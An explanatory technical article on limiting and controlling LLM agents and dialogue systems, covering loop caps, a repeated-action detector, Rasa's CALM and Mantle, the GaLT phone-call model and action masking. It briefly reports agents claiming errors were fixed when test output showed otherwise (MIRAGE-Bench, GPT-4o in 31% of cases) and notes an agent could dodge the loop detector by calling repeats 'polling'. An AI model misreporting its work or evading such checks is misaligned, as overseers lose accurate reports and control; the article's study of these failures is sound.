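Precision doesn't account for missed failures. A tool that reported one real failure and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100%.

The researchers looked for missed failures only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate. They reviewed 239 places that two other AI-based methods had flagged and found seven more failures, so recall is at most 68/75, or 90.7%, and could be much lower. One of these methods timed out or hit an error in 75 of the projects, and the other read only 12,958 of 34,634 files. If 1% of the 6,285 projects that the researchers didn't check for missed failures contained one each, recall would fall to about 49%.

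The filter may also have removed real failures in the original run. When the researchers reran the whole process twice on the same 264 projects, IAL-Scan produced the same 340 candidates both times, but the filter kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in the first rerun and 60 in the second.

For the confirmed cases, the reviewers established that the code allows a cycle with no effective limit, but not that anyone had seen the program run for ever. The study therefore doesn't measure how often these agents loop in use. It does show that some developers let the model decide when to stop, even though the frameworks provide limits.

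### Choosing a cap and placing it

According to Hou and colleagues, developers can limit the number of iterations in LangChain, turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and steps through the graph in LangGraph. CrewAI and AutoGen have similar limits. OpenAI's SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error when an agent exceeds its limit. Like Rasa's limit of ten predictions, these limits count steps without checking whether they are useful.

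Different caps protect against different problems:

| Cap on | Effective against | Can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A model that keeps asking for tools | One turn that starts a very slow tool |
| Retries of one call | The same error again and again | Switching between two failing calls |
| Time | A tool that never responds | Many unwanted bookings in a few seconds |
| Tokens or cost | A history that keeps growing | One cheap action with serious consequences |

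An agent that can change something outside the conversation needs more than one kind of stop condition. For example, a five-minute time limit won't prevent a booking agent from making 20 duplicate reservations if each takes a second. A limit of one new reservation per customer request would prevent the duplicates, but the agent could still search for tables indefinitely.

A cap also has to cover the whole cycle. Suppose the restaurant's agent may take up to ten turns to prepare a booking, and a second model then checks the result and can send it back for another attempt. The cap applies to each attempt, but the number of attempts is unlimited, so the total number of turns is also unlimited. Adding a cap of five attempts limits the total to 50 turns.

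The right cap on attempts depends on the task. In the robot experiment, a cap of 11 would not have reduced the success rate with plain images, because o1 solved nothing after that point. With exact descriptions, the same cap would have ended at least one run that later succeeded. There were only ten runs of each kind, so the figures of 11 and 15 should not serve as a general guide. Operators can check in their own logs how many successful runs each possible cap would have cut short.

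In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of continuously running agents fail. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, a shared chat service and command-line access. Shapira and colleagues observed action loops and uncontrolled resource use, and one of their eleven main case studies is about looping.

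The software could wake an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, as well as at scheduled times. If a cap of ten turns applies separately to each check, one agent can still take 480 turns a day. An agent with command-line access can also start a program that keeps running after the agent's turn ends. A developer therefore needs a daily budget across all runs, and an end time for every program or scheduled task the agent creates. The study doesn't show how often such loops happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately provoked failures. People started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled checks often didn't work.

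### A detector for repeated actions and results

A step limit still lets an agent waste every step up to that limit. A detector can stop the agent earlier by checking whether its recent actions and their results repeat. Checking actions alone would raise false alarms, since the same restaurant search can return something new after a table becomes free.

The following detector stops the agent if the same block of one to four steps occurs three times in a row, or if five steps in a row return only results the agent has already received. It handles polling (repeatedly checking for a change) separately.

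```
steps = empty list
seen = empty set
no_news = 0

after each action:
    action = tool name and tidied arguments
    result = output without timestamps or request numbers

    if this is an approved polling call:
        if its deadline has passed:
            stop("waited too long")
        otherwise continue the task and skip the checks below

    add (action, result) to steps

    for n from 1 to 4:
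        if the last 3n steps are the same n steps three times:
            stop("repeated steps")

    if result is in seen:
        no_news = no_news + 1
    else:
        add result to seen
        no_news = 0

    if no_news = 5:
        stop("no new results")
```

"Tidied" means the program ignores differences such as extra spaces or the order of named values. It must keep differences that matter, such as the date and the number of guests.

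We can work through three cases by hand. The real loop is the order search from *MIRAGE-Bench*, assuming that the missing element produced the same response each time. In the polling case, the restaurant's agent checks a payment every 30 seconds, with a deadline of ten minutes. In the reworded loop, it searches for the same table in different words:

| Case | Actions | Results | What the detector does |
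|---|---|---|---|
| Real loop | Click element 1492, three times | The same each time | Stops after the third click |
| Polling | Check the payment, four times | Pending, pending, pending, paid | Lets the task continue |
| Reworded loop | "Friday at seven", "7 pm Friday", "Friday evening, 19:00" and so on | No table, each time | Stops after the sixth search |

Without the exception for polling, the detector would have stopped the agent after the third "pending", just before the payment went through. The deadline is still necessary in case the payment service never responds. The developer, not the model, should decide which calls count as polling. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the detector by describing any repeated action as waiting.

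The first rule misses the reworded loop because the searches have different text. The second catches it because the answer never changes, but only after six searches. If the database also returned a different list of suggested restaurants each time, both rules would miss the loop. They would also miss a stalled agent that keeps checking new times without booking, because each check returns something new. Only a cap would end that stall.

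The second rule can also stop useful work. Suppose the agent saves the names of six guests, and the database returns "OK" each time. After the sixth name, the agent has received five results in a row that it had already seen, so the detector stops it. The developer can prevent this by having the database return each saved entry, such as "Guest 6: Maria". Before letting the detector interrupt customers, the developer should run it on recorded conversations and count how many successful ones it would have stopped.

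### After the stop

Stopping the agent doesn't undo anything it has already done. Suppose it tries to book a table three times, and the connection drops each time before the database can reply. The log shows three failures, but the database may have created a reservation on every attempt. The surrounding program should block new actions, then check each earlier one in the system it affected:

| Status | Example | Next step |
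|---|---|---|
| Completed | The database contains the reservation | Keep it, or cancel it if the customer doesn't want it |
| Failed | The database rejected the date | Correct the date before trying again |
| Unknown | The connection dropped before a reply | Look for the reservation before trying again |
| Still running | A script keeps searching for tables | End it and check what it changed |

An agent's own account is not enough to establish that a problem is solved. Models in *MIRAGE-Bench* wrote that a software error was fixed when the test output in their context still showed it. When tested in such situations, GPT-4o submitted its work or wrongly treated the problem as solved in 31% of cases.

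Giving each intended booking a unique number makes retries safer. The program creates the number before the first attempt and sends it with every retry. If the database already has a reservation with that number, it returns the existing one instead of creating another. The number must identify the customer's request, because a new number for each attempt would allow duplicates.

Before the agent continues, its input has to change. Restarting it with the same history may restart the loop, but deleting the whole history could make it book a table it has already reserved. The program can replace the repeated steps with a short, checked record, such as "One table is reserved for Friday at seven. Two duplicate reservations were cancelled. The confirmation has not been sent yet." The agent can then send the confirmation without trying to book again. If the program can't determine what happened,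 it should pass the conversation and the log to a member of staff and tell the customer that the booking is not yet confirmed.

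## Rasa's CALM and a phone-call system: letting written procedures limit the choice

A written procedure limits which actions can come next, so it acts before an agent starts to repeat itself, whereas a loop detector can act only afterwards. Rasa took this approach in CALM, its successor to policies like TED. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, by Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues at Rasa (2024), describes the system, in which a language model interprets the conversation and ordinary code chooses the next step.

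### From a message to a command

A developer writes each procedure, which Rasa calls a flow, as a list of steps. Simplified, the paper's flow for transferring money looks like this:

```
ask for the recipient
ask_amount: ask for the amount
check the balance
if there isn't enough money:
    say so, clear the amount, go to ask_amount
ask the customer to confirm
if she says no: cancel and end
transfer the money
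report success or failure, and end
```

When a customer sends a message, the language model receives the conversation so far, the available flows and the values that the current flow still needs. It then writes a few commands, usually one to three, from a short list. StartFlow begins a procedure, CancelFlow ends one and SetSlot stores a value. Other commands answer a question from documents, ask which of several tasks the customer means, or transfer the customer to a member of staff. A program checks the commands and follows the flow until it needs more input from the customer. By default, it sends only replies that a person wrote in advance.

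The flow doesn't mention corrections or interruptions. Rasa supplies general procedures for these and keeps unfinished flows on a stack. A new flow goes on top, and when it ends, the assistant returns to the one underneath.

### One transfer with a correction and an interruption

This trace combines several short examples from the paper:

| Customer | Commands from the model | What the program does |
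|---|---|---|
| "I want to transfer money" | StartFlow(transfer_money) | Asks for the recipient |
| "John" | SetSlot(recipient, John) | Asks for the amount |
| "$100" | SetSlot(amount, 100) | Checks the balance and asks her to confirm $100 to John |
| "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | SetSlot(amount, 45), StartFlow(check_balance) | Changes the amount, gives the balance, returns to the transfer and asks her to confirm $45 |
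| "Yes" | SetSlot(confirmation, true) | Sends $45 to John |

The bank can answer some questions completely from a log of the commands, stored values and steps. If the assistant asked for confirmation instead of sending the money, it did so because the flow puts confirmation before the transfer. A setting in the flow makes the assistant ask even if the model has already stored a "yes". The bank can also use the log to check whether the assistant checked the balance again after a correction, which matters if the customer raises the amount.

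The log doesn't show why the model chose a command. In another of the paper's examples, a customer corrects the amount by saying, "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110." A model could misread this as a request to cancel the transfer. The log would then contain CancelFlow, from which the developer could see that the model misread the message and that the flow was not at fault. To find out why the model misread it, the developer would need to change the conversation and run it again, as with any other language model.

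The right command can depend on a single earlier message. If a customer writes only "card", the assistant asks whether she wants to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it. If she then writes "cancel", the model should start the flow for cancelling a card. In the middle of a transfer, "cancel" would normally mean that the assistant should stop the transfer.

Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023) promised "zero hallucination" on the grounds that people write the replies. People control the wording, but not the values that the program inserts. If the model stores 450 instead of 45, the assistant uses a human-written sentence to ask the customer to confirm a transfer of $450, which gives her a chance to notice the error. Developers can also let a language model reword the replies, which Bocklisch and colleagues warn may change their meaning.

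### What Rasa's test compared

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older, intent-based approach. They ran both on 71 test conversations averaging 7.8 turns. The CALM assistant passed 95.8% and the older one 47.9%. The CALM assistant also needed fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 compared with 1,713.

In the largest of the paper's ten categories, CALM passed all 24 conversations and the older assistant passed 22. Almost the whole gap comes from the other 47 conversations, of which CALM passed 44 and the older assistant 12. Bocklisch and colleagues particularly credit CALM's handling of corrections and ambiguous requests.

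The developers used the same 71 conversations as a guide while building both assistants, so the results don't show how either would do on new ones. The tests also cover different paths through a conversation, not the many ways customers might word a request. Bocklisch and colleagues say readers shouldn't rely too heavily on the numbers.

The comparison also can't show how much the written procedures contributed, because CALM has both a much stronger language model and a different way of choosing actions. Separating the two effects would require a third assistant in which GPT-4 chose every action itself.

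There seems to be no independent test of CALM's performance. Zeng and Yan (2025), in *ADL*, compared CALM code with code in their own language for building chatbots, so they are independent of Rasa but not neutral. They concluded that CALM gives developers fine control over a conversation but makes unforeseen situations harder to handle. They didn't measure how well either design works, and said that researchers still need a suitable benchmark.

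### From fixed flows to optional limits

Rasa has since given the model more freedom. In *Behind the Release Notes*, Goerz (2025) announced autonomous steps, which let a model decide what to do within part of a flow. She explained that people comparing products or booking an appointment often change their minds, and such conversations don't fit a predefined process. In January 2026, she announced a tool that records every call to a language model, because without such records, judging the commands "becomes guesswork".

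In October 2026, Rasa (2026) released a beta version of Mantle, a new engine that runs alongside CALM. Rasa's *Guarantees & Guardrails* explains that in Mantle the model has full freedom by default, and each limit that a developer adds takes one decision away from it:

| The developer adds | The program enforces | The model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | What to say, which tools to use and in what order |
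| A condition on a paragraph of instructions | Removes the paragraph when the condition doesn't hold | Everything within the remaining instructions |
| A condition on a tool | Blocks the tool until the condition holds | When to try to use it |
| An ordered block of steps | The order of the steps | What to say within a conversational step, and which values to take from the customer's answers |

A bank could let the model discuss savings accounts freely but put the steps of a transfer in an ordered block. The block guarantees only the order of the steps. According to Rasa's *Constraint Table*, a customer can interrupt a block to do something else, and the assistant may never return to it, which would leave the transfer unfinished.

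### Predicting the next step of a phone call

A policy can also learn a procedure from examples rather than programmed rules. Hosseiny Marani, Schnaithmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Graph Integrated Language Transformers for Next Action Prediction in Complex Phone Calls*. They work for Infinitus, whose system phones people to collect healthcare information, such as insurance plan details. The existing system extracted information from each answer and used hand-written logic to pick one of 80 actions.

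Their new model, GaLT, receives only the other person's latest words and the list of actions the system has taken. It doesn't receive the earlier dialogue. A small transformer turns the words and actions into one vector, and a separate layer turns the sequence of actions into another. That layer learns which actions tend to occur together, as a graph of actions would record. GaLT then combines the two vectors:

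p = softmax(W(h_text ⊗ h_actions) + b)

Here ⊗ multiplies matching entries, W and b are learned, and p contains a probability for each of the 80 actions. A feature that is zero in either vector is also zero in the product, so both the words and the earlier actions affect the choice.

The team trained it on about 593,000 turns from 21,220 successful calls. In the scores below, weighted F1 gives common actions more influence, while macro F1 counts all 80 actions equally. BERT and DistilBERT are small language transformers.

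| Model | History it receives | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Earlier dialogue | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| BERT | Earlier actions | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| DistilBERT | Earlier actions | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GaLT, built on DistilBERT | Earlier actions, with the extra layer | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the dialogue with the list of actions, and the extra layer added less. The existing system also supplied the labels, and people corrected it when a call was in danger of failing. Because that system chose each action partly from the previous one, earlier actions were bound to be good predictors. A high score therefore mainly shows that GaLT learned to imitate the written procedure.

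Leaving out the dialogue also removes information that the procedure needs. Under one of the company's rules, the system should ask whether both numbers are correct if someone gives a prescription group number that matches the policy number they gave earlier. GaLT receives the new number but not the old one, so it can't compare them. At best it can learn how often the question comes up at that point.

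### The live comparison

In the live test, people who knew the old system answered calls from both it and GaLT. They made the calls harder, for example by mumbling or changing a piece of information. The researchers counted how many pieces of information each system collected and how many calls it finished, and asked the people for a rating from 1 to 5.

| Difficulty | Items collected, old system | Items collected, GaLT | Calls finished, old system | Calls finished, GaLT | Rating, old system | Rating, GaLT |
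|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23.1 | 25.4 | 90% | 100% | 3.48 | 3.20 |
| Medium | 18.4 | 23.3 | 70% | 100% | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| Hard | 18.3 | 21.4 | 62% | 78% | 2.00 | 1.93 |

Across all calls, GaLT collected 23.8 items on average and the old system 20.4, a statistically significant difference. The ratings did not differ significantly. The groups may have been very small, since the results for hard calls match five successes out of eight and seven out of nine, and the average numbers of items also fit those group sizes.

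GaLT had advantages besides flexibility. It didn't depend on a separate program to extract details, so that program's mistakes couldn't affect it. It had also learned from calls that people had helped to rescue. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a learned policy beats a written procedure in general. The old procedure might have done better with a more accurate extraction program.

Hosseiny Marani and colleagues acknowledge that GaLT is hard to interpret and "may show instability", including predicting an action unrelated to the conversation. They suggest that GaLT gets stuck in loops less often than other methods, but report no count of loops. They also trained it on data from which they had removed actions such as waiting or repeating the last sentence, so it couldn't learn from that data when to take those actions.

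### Blocking an action before the choice

GaLT learns which actions usually follow which, but an unusual action still gets some probability. Action masking rules out an action completely. Before softmax, the program sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity. Because e to the power of minus infinity is 0, that action gets a probability of 0, and softmax divides the whole probability among the rest:

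p(a) = m(a) e^(s(a)) / Σ m(b) e^(s(b))

Here s(a) is the score of action a, and m(a) is 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over all actions.

Suppose the customer has asked to send John $100 and then says, "Scratch that, I meant $45." She hasn't confirmed the new amount, so the bank's rules forbid the payment. The right action is to ask her to confirm $45. These scores are invented:

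| Action | Score | Probability without a mask | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the payment | 3.0 | 60.9% | 0% |
| Cancel the transfer | 2.0 | 22.4% | 57.4% |
| Ask her to confirm $45 | 1.5 | 13.6% | 34.8% |
| Show her balance | 0 | 3.0% | 7.8% |

Without the mask, greedy decoding sends money that the customer hasn't approved. With it, the assistant cancels the transfer, which the rules permit but the customer didn't request. The mask doesn't change the relative likelihood of the remaining actions, so cancelling is 1.65 times as likely as asking both before and after the mask is applied.

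Masking also makes the wrong action look more certain. Cancelling rises from 22.4% to 57.4%, enough to pass a fallback threshold of 0.4. An operator can avoid this by applying the threshold to the probabilities before masking. They can also log how much probability the mask removed. Here it removed 60.9%, a sign that the policy's predictions don't fit the situation. A handover to staff might then be safer than the next action on the list. At least one action must always stay permitted, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

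A language model writes its action as text, so a program can't block an action just by changing one score. Mantle instead leaves a forbidden tool out of the list the model receives. The model might still write the tool's name, and Rasa's *Execution Loop* describes a second check just before the tool runs. If the program can't evaluate a condition, it blocks the tool. Blocking is the safe choice for a payment, but a mistake in the condition could block every legitimate payment and leave the customer stuck.

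A mask enforces only the conditions that someone has written. Rivera, in *Card-order confirmation and delivery checks in Rasa*, describes a customer ordering a replacement card. The assistant has to check that she wants the card and that the bank allows delivery to her address. If the mask checks only for her confirmation, it allows the order as soon as she says yes, even if the bank doesn't allow delivery to that address.

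### Agents bound to a workflow

Unlike Rasa's test, newer studies compare free and restricted agents that use the same language model. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent received the whole procedure and all its tools in a single prompt. The other received only the current step and its tools, and a program chose the next step based on the tool's result.

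A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of correct values in the calls. GPT-4o's averages were:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All information available and all tools working | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply some information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

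The workflow made almost no difference when everything went well. It helped when the agent should have stopped, because an agent given the whole procedure often carried on after a failure or without the required information. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with the workflow, more than GPT-4o without it (0.564), but Llama 3.3 scored only 0.330 with it.

The workflow couldn't ensure that the values were right. In one case, the customer's credit score was 720, but the agent used 700, the example in the tool's description. Both kinds of agent made such mistakes, but Balaji and colleagues found fewer with the workflow.

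The models date from 2024, and Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the workflow design on more than 6,000 phone calls a day. Their score also measures whether the system makes the right tool calls in the right order, which is what the workflow enforces. It doesn't measure whether a customer with an unusual problem got help.

A workflow can also make results more consistent from run to run. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work for the bank BMO, combined a fixed graph of steps with stored state and instructions specific to each step. This increased the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs by 7.5 to 66 percentage points across all 18 pairings of benchmark and model. The gains come from all three elements together, so the fixed order may account for only part of them.

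Better models may need less of this help. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared four ways of giving agents the state of a booking task: the bare transcript, a checklist, instructions at every turn, and a program that refused actions that broke the rules. More capable agents did better with the first three. With the program, results did not vary with the agent's ability, because they depended on whether the program's record of the task was correct. Enforcement therefore helps weak agents most, and a mistake in the program's record can hold back even a strong agent.

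### Loops inside a written procedure

A program can follow a procedure perfectly and still loop if the procedure contains a loop. In the flow for transferring money, the assistant asks a customer without enough money for a different amount, with no limit on attempts. This is reasonable if she tries $100 and then $45. But if a fault makes the balance check fail every time, the assistant will reject every amount until she gives up. As with the restaurant form that kept asking for a cuisine, a cap on the steps after each message wouldn't help.

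The developer can count the failed checks and pass the customer to staff after three. The count has to be kept through interruptions, or a customer who keeps asking about her balance between attempts could retry without limit. In Zeng and Yan's language, a developer can add `tries: 3` to a jump, but retries are unlimited without it.

Rasa's documentation is inconsistent about whether Mantle allows such loops. The *Constraint Table* says an ordered block never moves backward, but *Ordered block steps* describes using `next` to jump backward. A developer should test this before relying on an ordered block to prevent a loop.

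Loops can also occur in the software around a procedure. In late October 2026, Rasa fixed a fault in assistants that use a language model to reword replies. When the model provider returned an error, the assistant could keep calling the model and stop replying. It now sends the original wording instead.

Written procedures make loops easier to find before customers run into them. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that a fixed workflow's structure, including its loops, can be read directly from its source code. A developer could list every path that leads back to an earlier step and check that each has a limit. With a learned policy like GaLT, they can only run conversations and see whether any loop.

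### Writing the rules or learning them

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that code should control repeating, branching and stopping, because a step that must happen exactly as specified shouldn't depend on sampling from a probability distribution. Zeng and Yan argue the opposite for customer service. They expect assistants with rigid procedures to "fall apart" once customers can say what they like, and they think writing code for every conversation would be too slow, if not impossible.

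This objection applies only partly to CALM, because its flows describe only the task and the model interprets what the customer says. The objection is stronger when the task itself is open-ended, such as helping someone choose a restaurant. Rasa's move to autonomous steps and then to Mantle suggests that fixed flows were too restrictive for some of its customers.

Learned policies save the work of writing rules but can be harder to change. Hosseiny Marani and colleagues say GaLT needs more training even to add or remove a single action. With CALM, a developer can insert a step into a flow and know exactly where it will run. With a general-purpose language model, the developer can change the instructions without retraining, but the model may not follow them.

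Plain-language instructions are also harder to check. Zeng and Yan rewrote one of Rasa's example flows, which blocks a bank card, as instructions for a language model. In the CALM version, every path ends with the step that updates the card's status. In the rewritten version, if a customer's card was stolen, the assistant tells her the bank will block it, offers her a new one and confirms her address, but the instructions for that path omit the status update. The model might update the status anyway, but if it doesn't, the customer could be left with a stolen card that still works. A program could find the same omission in a CALM flow by checking that every path reaches the required step.

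A system can use both approaches in one task. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model works out where the customer's request stands in a written workflow, and code stores the result. By default, *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks, lets the agent prepare a request but submits it only after the customer has confirmed the required details. In the restaurant's assistant, the model could similarly talk about the terrace or suggest another evening, while the program would block the reservation tool until the customer had confirmed the day, time and number of guests.
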